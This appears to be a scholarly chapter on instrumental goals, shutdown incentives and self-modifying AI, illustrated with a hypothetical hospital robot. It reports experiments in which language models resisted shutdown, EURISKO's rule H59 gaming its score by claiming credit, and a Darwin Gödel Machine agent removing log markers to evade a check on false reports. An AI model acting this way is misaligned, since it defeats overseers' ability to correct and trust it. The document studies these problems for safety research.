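Two sets of theorems support similar conclusions about much more general agents. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) imagine a universe divided into regions, where an agent can act in each region and can do more with more resources. The agent scores the final state of each region and chooses the strategy with the highest total score. If it doesn't care what happens in one region, can take resources there without any lasting loss, and could do strictly better elsewhere with those resources than without them, then every optimal strategy takes something from that region.

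For example, suppose the hospital robot can make 10 deliveries on its own battery and 12 if it takes a spare battery from the laundry. If its only goal is to make as many deliveries as possible, every optimal plan takes the battery. If it also values leaving the battery in the laundry as much as one delivery, it will still take it, because it gains two deliveries, but it will leave the battery there if it values doing so as much as three.

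Benson-Tilsen and Soares use their model to answer people who expect powerful machines to ignore humans or trade with them. Their agent leaves a region alone only if taking its resources isn't worthwhile, and it trades only as long as trading yields more than force. They also describe a small universe of bits in which the agent scores points for ones and can burn any bit for energy. If enough zeros remain elsewhere, the agent burns every bit, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about.

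"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" says that its proofs aren't mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's arguments convincing. Its assumptions are more questionable. The model divides the universe into regions that affect each other only through the agent's resources, and it assumes that the agent always finds the best strategy. It also treats the agent as separate from the universe it acts on, so it can represent self-preservation only crudely, for instance by stipulating that the agent can do nothing useful once a region enters a certain state.

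*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) deals with shutdown more directly. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and studies optimal behaviour in environments with finitely many states. It counts the ways of assigning a set of rewards to the states, rather than assuming a particular goal.

Suppose the robot has to settle in one of four states forever: switched off, at the dock, at the pharmacy or at the ward. Four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. In 18 of them, the highest reward goes to a state where the robot is on, so an optimal robot avoids shutdown under 75 percent of the assignments. Turner and colleagues prove a much more general version of this result for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single final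 state while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open.

The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In Turner and colleagues' main example, an agent that cares only about the next step's reward has no bias towards the side with more options. They acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, so reward assignments aren't all equally likely in practice. They only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

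Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended the work from optimal agents to many decision procedures that someone can redirect to a different goal. A planner that reads its goal from a file seems to be a clear example. But these results still concern what happens across many goals, while a hospital usually knows which goal it has given its robot.

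### Gallow's and Thorstad's objections

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow considers an agent with randomly chosen desires and reaches a weaker conclusion than Bostrom. According to Clark, Gallow finds that such an agent would be biased towards preserving its desires and towards choices that leave it more options later. But Gallow thinks we shouldn't give better than even odds that the agent will act to promote its own survival.

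Clark replies that self-preservation can arise without a bias across random goals, because if a goal takes a certain amount of time to achieve, shutting the agent down earlier makes success less likely by definition. Our robot shows how Gallow and Clark can both be right. A random goal might be "robot off" or "robot at dock", and neither gives the robot a reason to cover its switch. But the hospital chose a goal that takes four steps to achieve. Clark concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict what an agent will do.

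Thorstad objects to using instrumental convergence to argue that AI will permanently disempower humanity. That argument requires agents to pursue power to a catastrophic degree, which is a much stronger claim than that power would be useful to them. Even if Turner and colleagues are right that agents tend to resist shutdown, an agent could do so without disempowering anyone, as the hospital robot does when it covers its switch and then delivers insulin.

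Thorstad also objects to counting rewards. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, in which it does things like count sheep. If we replaced "switched off" with nine such states in our example, nine of the robot's twelve places to settle would be in Dreamland and, by the same count, it would prefer Dreamland 75 percent of the time. Either this is an easy solution to the shutdown problem, or a count of states is a poor guide to what agents will want. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, which seems more plausible. Being able to swap, mathematically, the values someone places on helping an old lady and robbing her doesn't make that person likely to prefer robbing her.

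This is a strong objection to forecasting an unknown agent's goals by counting. It has less force against the switch example, which doesn't depend on counting. We could divide "switched off" into nine states, and the planner would still cover the switch, because the insulin isn't on the ward in any of them.

In a second paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad argues that agents may have many different goals, some of which conflict with self-preservation. He compares an agent to his dog, who would prefer to eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. A human request to shut down might likewise change what an agent wants to do, and it is also evidence that continuing could be harmful.

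Thorstad is right that the outcome depends on which goals an agent has and how it weighs them. Suppose the robot loses 50 points if it covers its switch after a nurse asks it to stop. It will let her switch it off if the delivery is worth 20 points, but will cover the switch if the delivery is worth 60. If the planner's only goal is "insulin at ward", her request has no effect on its plan. Thorstad reports that when he told a language model to cure cancer as fast as possible and suggested infecting everyone with tumours, it refused on moral grounds. A planner would reject that plan on moral grounds only if someone had programmed it to.

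Thorstad also discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems, then warned them that requesting the next problem would shut them down. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. A prompt to comply with shutdown cut this to 2 percent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad regards this as weak evidence about catastrophes, partly because nothing in the task was harmful. Telling a language model to allow shutdown makes resistance less likely, whereas requiring our planner to leave the switch uncovered removes every plan that covers it.

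### Managing instrumental goals

In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) argues against treating instrumental goals as bugs. He uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which refers to what an end requires in order to come about. A house, for example, requires bricks and beams. Similarly, once designers impose an end on an AI system that operates over a long period in a particular environment, certain conditions become necessary for success. Fourie thinks other instrumental goals arise by accident, when a system meets circumstances its designers didn't anticipate. He recommends managing both kinds, for example by limiting what a system can do or shortening its planning horizon.

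Landmarks closely match hypothetical necessity, and the switch example partly supports Fourie. The hospital can stop the robot from covering its switch by deleting *cover_switch*, much as a programmer would fix a bug. But a four-step task still requires the switch to be covered, so the robot can no longer do the task while the nurse keeps to her routine.

Shortening the horizon works better in some cases. The hospital could divide the delivery into two tasks, "pick up the insulin" and "insulin at ward", each taking two steps. If the nurse restarts her count with each task, the robot can complete both without covering the switch. If she doesn't, she will switch it off when it reaches the ward, with the insulin still in its gripper. The hospital then loses a delivery but keeps a working switch, which it may prefer.

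Learned agents can face a similar tradeoff. Thorstad describes a method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues that trains agents to be neutral about how long they operate, so that they have less reason to resist shutdown. He objects that such an agent may pass up a longer run in which it could do much more, and that there is no limit to how much it could lose. The objection is fair, but the loss could be acceptable if the longer runs are the dangerous ones.

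### Finding the best plan or a good enough one

So far, the nurse has always come. Suppose instead that she comes on 10 percent of days, and the robot can't predict which. Each step costs one point, and a delivery is worth $v$ points. If the robot covers the switch, it takes five steps and always succeeds. If it doesn't, it succeeds in four steps on nine days out of ten and wastes three steps on the other. A planner that maximises expected points will cover the switch when

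$$v - 5 > 0.9(v - 4) + 0.1(-3)$$

which simplifies to $v > 11$. The more the hospital values the delivery, the more reason the robot has to guard its switch.

A satisficing planner, in Simon's sense, looks only for a plan that is good enough. If it accepts any plan with at least an 85 percent chance of success and tries shorter plans first, it will choose the plan that leaves the switch uncovered, which works 90 percent of the time. If the hospital raises the standard to 95 percent, the planner has to cover the switch. Even at 85 percent, a planner that tries plans in a different order might cover the switch, because that plan also meets the standard. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a similar point about more powerful systems, warning that satisficing may not be safe because a system could meet its threshold by building a powerful agent that pursues the goal for it.

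Whether a symbolic planner guards the robot's off switch depends mostly on what its model contains. A longer horizon or a better optimiser won't lead it to do so unless the model includes both something that could stop the robot and some way to prevent it. If the model includes both, the planner's behaviour then depends on whether the task lasts longer than the robot can expect to stay on. Satisficing, which means accepting any successful plan, helps only when the interruption is uncertain. If the nurse always comes to switch the robot off after the third step, even a satisficing planner has to cover the switch to finish a four-step task.

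An engineer can check for some of these goals before the robot runs by deleting every operator that makes "switch covered" true and running the planner again. If the task had a plan before and has none now, "switch covered" is a landmark. This test would catch the case where the nurse always comes but miss the one where the nurse comes on 10 percent of days, because the robot can often succeed without the cover. To catch the second case, the engineer would have to compare the plans the robot chooses with and without *cover_switch*. Neither test would help if the robot could block the switch in a way the model leaves out, such as parking with its switch against a wall.

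## Whether goals survive when a system rewrites its own rules

An engineer who checks the hospital robot's planner for unwanted goals is checking only the current version of the program. If the robot can edit its own operators or its goal, the result may be out of date within hours.

Many symbolic systems could rewrite their own rules, because their designers store rules and goals in much the same way as facts. A planning robot's goal and operators, for example, are entries in its problem and domain files. In Lisp, the language of much early AI, a program is a list that another program can take apart and rebuild. This ability is appealing because a system might improve its rules without waiting for a programmer.

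Suppose the robot has the goal "medicine at ward" and gets a new operator, *set_goal*, which replaces the goal formula in its problem file. A STRIPS planner wouldn't use it to switch to an easy goal like "robot at dock", because its goal test checks whether the medicine is at the ward, and editing the file doesn't move the medicine. But if a programmer wrote the test as "whatever condition is in the problem file holds", then *set_goal(robot at dock)* would be a complete plan for a robot already at its dock. So a system's goal may not survive if it judges the future by the goal it will have then, rather than the goal it has now. When Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that capable agents would protect their goals, they had in mind agents that judge by their present ones.

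### EURISKO's heuristics

The best-known symbolic program that rewrote its own rules is EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat conceived at Stanford in 1976. His earlier program, AM, used a fixed set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, to modify and combine concepts. It started from set theory and arrived at concepts such as prime numbers. The heuristics became less useful as AM moved into new areas, so Lenat wanted a program that could find new heuristics.

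Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that stores each heuristic as a "unit" with named slots, just as it stores a number or a weapon in a war game. A heuristic can therefore work on other heuristics or on itself. Each unit has a Worth between 0 and 1,000, which rises or falls with experience. When several heuristics apply to a task, the program gives priority to those with higher Worth, other things being equal.

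Each weapon in the war game has two such numbers, because a weapon can be useless on a ship while its unit is still worth thinking about. The energy gun's Worth fell from 500 to 100 after simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to stop it. Its MyWorth, which records how useful the unit has been to EURISKO's research, fell only from 500 to 400.

Some of EURISKO's changes to its own rules worked well. A companion paper, *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983), describes a heuristic, R26, that was productive but used a great deal of computing time. EURISKO applied R26 to itself and produced a version that ran only when there was time to spare. The new version gained Worth as the original lost it, and EURISKO eventually archived the original.

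EURISKO also tried to generalise a successful heuristic, H12, by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The new version appeared relevant much more often, but was truly relevant no more often than H12. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against ever replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Since most of these were probably too sweeping, the program gave each one only some chance of being followed.

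Changes to the underlying code usually went worse. EURISKO tried replacing Lisp's equality test with a faster, stricter one throughout its code. This occasionally helped, but most of the replacements introduced bugs. Lenat had also stored the program's main control loop as editable units so that EURISKO could improve it, and reports that its changes always caused bugs.

### The rule that took credit for others' discoveries

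One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what was so good about it. After monitoring it closely, he found that whenever a conjecture with high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The journalist George Johnson, who interviewed Lenat, retold the story in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) and wrote that the rule did nothing else of use.

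H59 could rise without any desire for credit, because EURISKO kept generating new rules and promoting those with good records, however they got them. The program still preferred rules with high Worth, so an engineer who checked only whether it still had its original goal would have found nothing wrong, even though H59 had broken the connection between a rule's Worth and its usefulness.

The same thing could happen in the hospital. Suppose the robot ranks its route-finding rules by the number of successful deliveries credited to each in a log. A new rule, number 14, never finds a route but writes "rule 14" beside every successful delivery, so it soon reaches the top of the ranking.

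Lenat found this sort of trick particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program couldn't modify. The drawback is that the program can't improve the protected code. The protection also has to cover the right things. If the hospital protects the program that ranks the rules but lets the rules write to the log, rule 14 will keep its place in the ranking.

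Another odd heuristic appeared during what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment". The heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and EURISKO should eliminate them. It was machine-made itself, and by luck EURISKO chose it as one of the first to eliminate, so Lenat didn't have to do anything. If EURISKO had deleted 20 machine-made heuristics in random order, it would on average have lost nine or ten of the others before deleting this one.

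Lenat also supervised EURISKO. While it was designing fleets for a war game, he reviewed its results about every 12 hours of machine time, removed heuristics he thought were invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. So even where the program kept its goals, this isn't good evidence that it would have kept them without his intervention.

### The dispute over EURISKO's results

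EURISKO is famous mainly because its fleets won a national tournament of the war game Traveller in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat credited the win about 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to the program, and said neither could have won alone. Outsiders could not easily check this split because he published descriptions of the program but not its code.

Critics had similar complaints about AM. Ritchie and Hanna's *AM* (1984) used it as an example of research built on impressive programs whose techniques remain obscure. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Haase partly reimplemented both programs and examined AM's most celebrated step, from sets to numbers. In Haase's account, AM had only produced a special kind of list, and Lenat supplied much of the meaning by naming it "Numbers". Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* conceded that learning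 new heuristics was much harder than it had first seemed.

The source code for AM and EURISKO was missing for decades, and Lenat said he hadn't kept a copy. In November 2023, after his death, a Lisp programmer searched for file names from Lenat's thesis and found the source of both programs in an archive of old Stanford files. White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that a password had protected these files while Lenat was alive. Another programmer soon got EURISKO running with almost no changes, and seveno4 gives instructions in *EURISKO* for running it on a modern version of Interlisp.

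The recovery shows that the program was real, but not how many of the discoveries depended on Lenat's choices each morning. The story of H59 is easier to believe than the stories of success because it requires no creativity from the program, only a score that the rules could influence. Lenat also had little reason to invent a failure that made his own design look bad.

### Goals that outlast their purpose in NARS

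A goal can also be lost while every rule stays the same. NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, is a program that Pei Wang designed to work with too little knowledge and too few resources. Wang, Li and Hammer (2018), in *Self in NARS, an AGI System*, explain that it attaches two numbers to each belief. If $w$ is the total amount of evidence and $w^+$ is the amount in favour, then the frequency $f$ and the confidence $c$ are

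$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w+1}$$

(The 1 is a default that a designer can change.) The frequency is the share of evidence in favour, and the confidence grows as evidence for or against comes in.

Goals have a similar pair of numbers, called a desire-value. Wang's chapter *The self-organization of goals* defines it as the truth-value of the statement that the goal is desired. When NARS derives a new goal from an old one, it doesn't pursue the new goal immediately. It adjusts the desire-value first, so that other goals can count for or against it. According to Hahm, Xu and Wang (2021), in *Goal Generation and Management in NARS*, the system then calculates

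$$d = c\,(f - 0.5) + 0.5$$

and pursues the goal if $d$ is above a threshold.

Suppose the hospital robot worked this way with a threshold of 0.85. A heavy door slows its deliveries, and each slow delivery adds one unit of evidence that "door propped open" is desirable.

| Situation | Evidence for | Evidence against | $d$ | Props the door open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one delivery | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | No |
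| After two deliveries | 2 | 0 | 0.83 | No |
| After three deliveries | 3 | 0 | 0.88 | Yes |
| The hospital ends the deliveries | 3 | 0 | 0.88 | Yes |
| A fire officer objects, adding three units against | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | No |

In the fourth row, the robot props the door open for deliveries it no longer makes. NARS doesn't permanently record which goal another goal came from, so ending the deliveries doesn't automatically end the goal of propping the door open. NARS discards low-priority items when it runs short of space, so the robot may eventually lose this goal, depending on what else it has to process.

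A derived goal can also work against the goal it was derived from. If propping the door open sets off an alarm that locks the pharmacy, the robot can't make its deliveries. The robot derived the goal from a belief that an open door helps, based on experience that didn't yet include the alarm.

Wang calls this "goal alienation" and thinks it is unavoidable in any truly intelligent system. A system with limited resources can't keep track of every link between its goals, and a derived goal may still serve some other purpose after its parent goal is gone. People make music and play games for fun, whatever purpose these activities originally served. Wang concludes that a system would be no more intelligent than a conventional computer if it derived only goals it could prove consistent with its original ones.

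There are options between these two extremes. The plans that Bordini and colleagues propose already drop their subgoals once the agent believes the main goal is achieved. A hospital could require the robot to keep the links for a few important goals, or to derive "door propped open" again every morning, and let it forget the rest. Wang's examples show that alienated goals can be valuable, but not that a designer would approve of the ones a particular machine ends up with. Hahm and colleagues accept that NARS might stop desiring its original goals after running for a very long time.

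Lenat's remedy would help little here, because the robot's goals change through ordinary reasoning from experience. Even with every inference rule in protected code, the robot could still prop the door open. Wang concludes that limiting a system's original goals isn't enough to control it, and that its experience matters just as much.

### The Gödel machine's condition for a rewrite

Wang rejects proof as a requirement for adopting new goals, whereas the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber required it for any self-modification. His Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is a theoretical design for a program that can rewrite every part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites.

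The machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment, and runs a search for proofs alongside it. The search begins from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its own initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function. It looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to that program is worthwhile. The machine switches only if it proves that

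$$E[U \mid \text{switch now}] > E[U \mid \text{keep the present program and go on searching}]$$

where $E[U]$ is expected utility. The right-hand side includes any better rewrite that the present program might find later, so it isn't enough for the new program to beat the old one as it stands. Suppose a new route planner would save the hospital robot 90 minutes over the rest of its working life, but would also end the search for improvements. If the present program would go on to find a planner that saves 180 minutes, even after allowing for the delay, the robot should keep searching. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is optimal in this sense, provided that its axioms are correct.

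This condition protects the machine's goal without a special rule. Suppose the utility function counts medicine deliveries, and the search reaches a program that counts hours spent at the dock instead. That program would deliver less medicine. The machine evaluates the change with its present utility function, so it won't find a proof in favour of the change unless its axioms are faulty.

The condition also protects a goal that the designers got wrong. If the utility function adds up the numbers it receives on a reward input, and the machine can prove that tampering with the input would raise them, tampering satisfies the condition. H59 would have met a similar standard if EURISKO's goal had been for its heuristics to have high Worth.

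The main practical difficulty is finding the proofs. EURISKO could not prove in advance that adding a time limit to R26 would help, and found out by trying it. A machine that must prove each change beforehand will miss many good ones. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine has to ignore some improvements because they have no proof in its formal system.

### The Löbian obstacle

A more surprising difficulty would remain even if proofs were easy to find. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They wanted an agent that could approve a successor much like itself, which could in turn approve another, like tiles repeating across a floor.

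Suppose the hospital robot takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system $T$, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to replace itself with a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. The old robot can't check each of the successor's future actions in advance, because it doesn't know what situations will come up, and a successor that never did anything new would hardly be worth building. It has to approve the successor on general grounds:

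1. The old robot reads the successor's code and verifies that it acts only when $T$ proves the action safe.
2. So if the successor takes some action, $T$ proves that this action is safe.
3. If $T$ proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
4. Therefore whatever the successor does will be safe.

The third step looks harmless, since the old robot relies on $T$ for everything it does. But the robot needs to prove this step within $T$, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents it. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Löb's theorem states that, for any sufficiently strong system $T$,

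$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi$$

So $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" only when $T$ can already prove that the action is safe. This doesn't help with actions the robot can't check in advance.

Adding the missing principle to $T$ as an axiom for every statement would produce an inconsistent system. The new system would prove "if this system proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem it would prove that 0 = 1. From this contradiction it could prove that any action was safe.

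The old robot can't approve the successor because it acts only on proofs in $T$, and $T$ can't establish its own trustworthiness. For the same reason, the robot can't give a general proof that its own actions tomorrow will be safe, even if nobody rewrites anything. The obstacle doesn't mean that $T$ is unreliable or that the successor is dangerous. A human engineer who trusts $T$ could approve the successor immediately.

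Many useful rewrites avoid the problem. If a new sorting routine provably gives the same output as the old one in less time, the robot can compare the two routines without judging whether all its future decisions are safe. The problem arises when the robot has to trust its successor's new conclusions. A Gödel machine could face the same problem if its case for switching to a new program depends on that program's later proofs being correct.

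### Partial solutions

One way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker system. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the principle that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ add the same principle about $T_1$, and so on. A robot that uses $T_3$ can approve a successor that uses $T_2$, because $T_3$ includes the principle that whatever $T_2$ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses $T_1$, which can approve one that uses $T_0$, so the series ends after three replacements. A designer could start at $T_{1000}$ instead, but each robot would still have to use a weaker system than its predecessor, even though it is meant to be an improvement.

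Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical constructions that let an agent approve successors without moving down such a list. They thought these constructions showed that the obstacle can be avoided, but didn't satisfactorily explain why an agent should trust itself. They described their extension to probability and expected utility as very crude.

Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented part of this work in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). HOL is a logic that engineers use to verify hardware and software. Fallenstein and Kumar programmed a proof assistant to use the principle "if HOL proves this statement, then it is true". This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because they added an assumption, which HOL can't prove, that very large infinite sets exist. With an endless series of such assumptions, they could extend the method to systems that replace themselves.

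Too much trust in a successor's reasoning can also keep an agent from reaching its goal. Suppose a robot has to press a button at some point but would slightly prefer not to do it now. It reasons that its successor will either press the button or prove that a later robot will. If it trusts that proof, it concludes that it can safely leave the button to the successor. Every later robot reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox. A solution to the Löbian obstacle has to let an agent trust its successors without allowing this argument.

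Later work relaxed the demand for proof. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. They showed that it learns to trust its own future beliefs, in a precise but limited sense. The procedure produces only beliefs, so the designer of a self-modifying agent still has to decide how the agent should act on them.

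### Testing changes instead of proving them

The Löbian obstacle did not affect EURISKO, which accepted new rules without proof and judged them by their records. An agent that requires proof may reject a good successor, while a program like EURISKO may promote a useless rule. In a hospital, rejecting a good successor is usually the safer mistake, because staff keep a robot they already know. But if one of the robot's axioms wrongly states that the delivery log is always accurate, the robot might still prove that rule 14 is its best route-finder.

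In practice, self-modifying programs have relied on tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with experiments. A language model edits the code of a programming agent, and the system tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions to build on. The agents' score on a standard test of fixing real software bugs rose from 20 to 50 percent.

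The researchers also tried to use the system to stop its agents from falsely reporting that they had run tools, such as tests of their code. They detected false reports using special markers in the agent's log. One version of the agent evaded the check by removing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. Putting the checking program in protected code, as Lenat did, would not have prevented this if the agent could still edit the markers.

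## Whether a goal written in logic is easier to get right than a learned one

The markers that the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent removed were a stand-in for honest reports. People who favour goals written in logic hope to avoid such mistakes by stating exactly what they want. But an exact statement helps with only some of the reasons a machine can do the wrong thing.

Suppose the hospital robot has to clear expired medicine off the pharmacy counter, and it throws away medicine that a patient needs. At least three errors could explain this:

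- In a specification error, the designer states the wrong goal. The goal was "the counter is empty", so the robot binned everything on it.
- In a modelling error, the system represents the world wrongly. The goal was "no expired medicine on the counter", but the robot's records contained the wrong date.
- In a learning error, the system acquires a goal that its trainers didn't intend. All the expired medicine in its training examples came in brown boxes, and it learned to throw away brown boxes.

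*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes specification errors from learning errors, noting that a system may fail to internalise a goal even if its designers specified it correctly.

### What designers can do with an explicit goal

An engineer can read "the counter is empty" in the robot's problem file and correct it before the robot moves. Nobody can yet do this reliably with a language model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that investigations of misbehaviour at the AI company Anthropic often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic's newest model is also much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

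An explicit rule also still applies when designers add other rules. In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge whether a response broke a rule written in plain English. One response told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and didn't suggest asking a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the response against the whole OpenAI Model Spec, which contains the same rule. The models' inconsistencies were almost always lenient in this way, and every model became less consistent as the set of rules grew. Further training and clearer rules made the models more consistent, but prompts for structured reasoning didn't reliably do so.

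A planner can check a formal constraint the same way whether it has one or a thousand. However, it would need a formal definition of "regulated advice", which the language model did not need.

Designers can also check formal rules for conflicts and prove what a system will do, but only if the language is simple enough. For full first-order logic, no procedure can correctly decide in every case whether a set of rules is consistent. Designers therefore use more limited languages, which can express less.

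### Weld and Etzioni's file-deleting agent

A goal formula constrains only what it mentions. In an example from *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), a user tells a software agent to reduce disk use below 90 percent, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX documents without backing them up. In another, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. Both agents achieve their stated goals, which don't mention preserving files or keeping the highway clear.

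Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids robots to injure people. Weld and Etzioni didn't try to define harm in general. Instead, they added two kinds of constraint to a classical planner. The stronger one is *dont-disturb(C)*, where $C$ is a logical sentence. Let $W_0$ be the initial state, let $W_j$ be the state after the $j$th of $n$ actions, and let $\theta$ fill in the variables in $C$ with particular objects. A plan satisfies the constraint when

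$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta, \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta \quad \text{for every } j \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n$$

So if $C$ is true of something at the start, no step of the plan may make it false. The agent doesn't have to repair existing violations, so if $C$ requires a user's files to be private and one is already public, the agent can leave it public. This makes any set of these constraints consistent, since a plan with no steps satisfies them all.

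To protect the LaTeX files, the user could give the agent this constraint:

$$\textit{dont-disturb}\big(\textit{written\_to\_tape}(f) \vee \textit{isa}(f, \textit{file})\big)$$

Everything that is a file at the start must remain a file or have a copy on tape. A *dont-disturb* constraint overrides the user's goal, so the agent should refuse the request if it can free enough space only by breaking the constraint.

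Before the planner adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint and works out when the effect would break it. Deleting *paper.tex* breaks the constraint above if *paper.tex* isn't on tape. The planner then has four possible repairs:

| Repair | When it works | Deleting *paper.tex* |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Fails, because the file existed |
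| Confront | The effect occurs only under a condition that the planner can prevent | Fails, because deletion always removes the file |
| Evade | The planner can satisfy the constraint another way | Works, if the agent copies the file to tape |
| Refuse | Always | The planner drops the deletion and looks for another way to free space |

The weaker constraint, *restore(C)*, requires only that whatever was true at the start is true again at the end, unless this conflicts with the user's goal. For example, an agent that uncompresses old mail to search it has to compress it again afterward, unless the user wanted it uncompressed. The planner first finds a plan for the goal, then adds clean-up goals and abandons any it can't achieve. Cleaning up can also make a new mess, so if wiping a counter drops crumbs on the floor, the planner has to plan to sweep the floor or catch the crumbs.

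For the hospital robot's off switch, *restore* would require only that the switch is uncovered at the end of a delivery, while *dont-disturb* would require it at every step.

### What the constraints leave out

Suppose the agent can also empty a file. Emptying *paper.tex* frees disk space, and it is still a file, so the constraint allows it. The user could add a constraint about contents, but then the agent might move the document somewhere she will never find it. Each constraint protects only what she thought of and had a term for.

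Weld and Etzioni identified several other things their constraints can't express, including moderation. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, but neither constraint can make the agent break as few as possible. To find the plan that breaks the fewest, the agent might have to compare every plan that works. A full utility function has the same problem, and Weld and Etzioni set it aside because it would require too much computation. Their constraints also can't weigh one harm against another, so a worthless file with *dont-disturb* protection can block an urgent request.

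The constraints don't cover harm through inaction either. Weld and Etzioni considered making the agent prevent other people's violations too, but expected users to find this extremely annoying. An agent that doesn't know what people are trying to do might tidy up while they are still working, or spend all its time looking for dangers.

Their planner also assumes that it has complete and correct information about the initial state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has predictable effects. If the records wrongly show *paper.tex* as backed up, the planner will approve a plan that destroys the only copy, because the constraint does not prevent this kind of modelling error.

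### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees that don't require such certainty about the world. Their proposal for "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts:

- A world model predicts how the system's outputs will affect the world, including how uncertain those predictions are.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on a probability, to show that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

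For our robot, the specification might be that it has less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of bringing a patient the wrong drug. The world model would have to cover the robot's sensors, the pharmacy's labels and the staff.

Like Bringsjord's team, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide this assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

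The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps. A property the verifier has proved will then hold in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90 percent for 100 steps and about 37 percent for 1,000.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the actions each person might take and requiring the specification to hold for all of those actions. This avoids having to predict exactly what the nurse will do, but it can make the verifier too cautious to be useful. If any visitor might step in front of the robot at any moment, the verifier may not approve any plan that moves it.

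One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because the AI's model might be accurate but impossible for people to check. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that models of human behaviour may have to trade interpretability against accuracy.

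The specification is at least as difficult. Engineers already write formal specifications for limited properties, such as avoiding collisions. Dalrymple and colleagues describe different levels of specification, the most ambitious of which completely specifies what people want in every context. At a middle level, the specification is a logical formula, but learned networks interpret some of its terms. For example, the rule "never strike a patient" would be explicit, but a network would determine what counts as a patient.

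In 2026, the three parts are at different stages. Verification is advancing quickly, and Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists a post reporting that language models are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale. Verifiable world models are further off. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents them as a vision but cites early successes, such as learned models with a measurable error. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions aren't enough to make a world model safe. Errors can also enter through observations, planning, execution or later updates.

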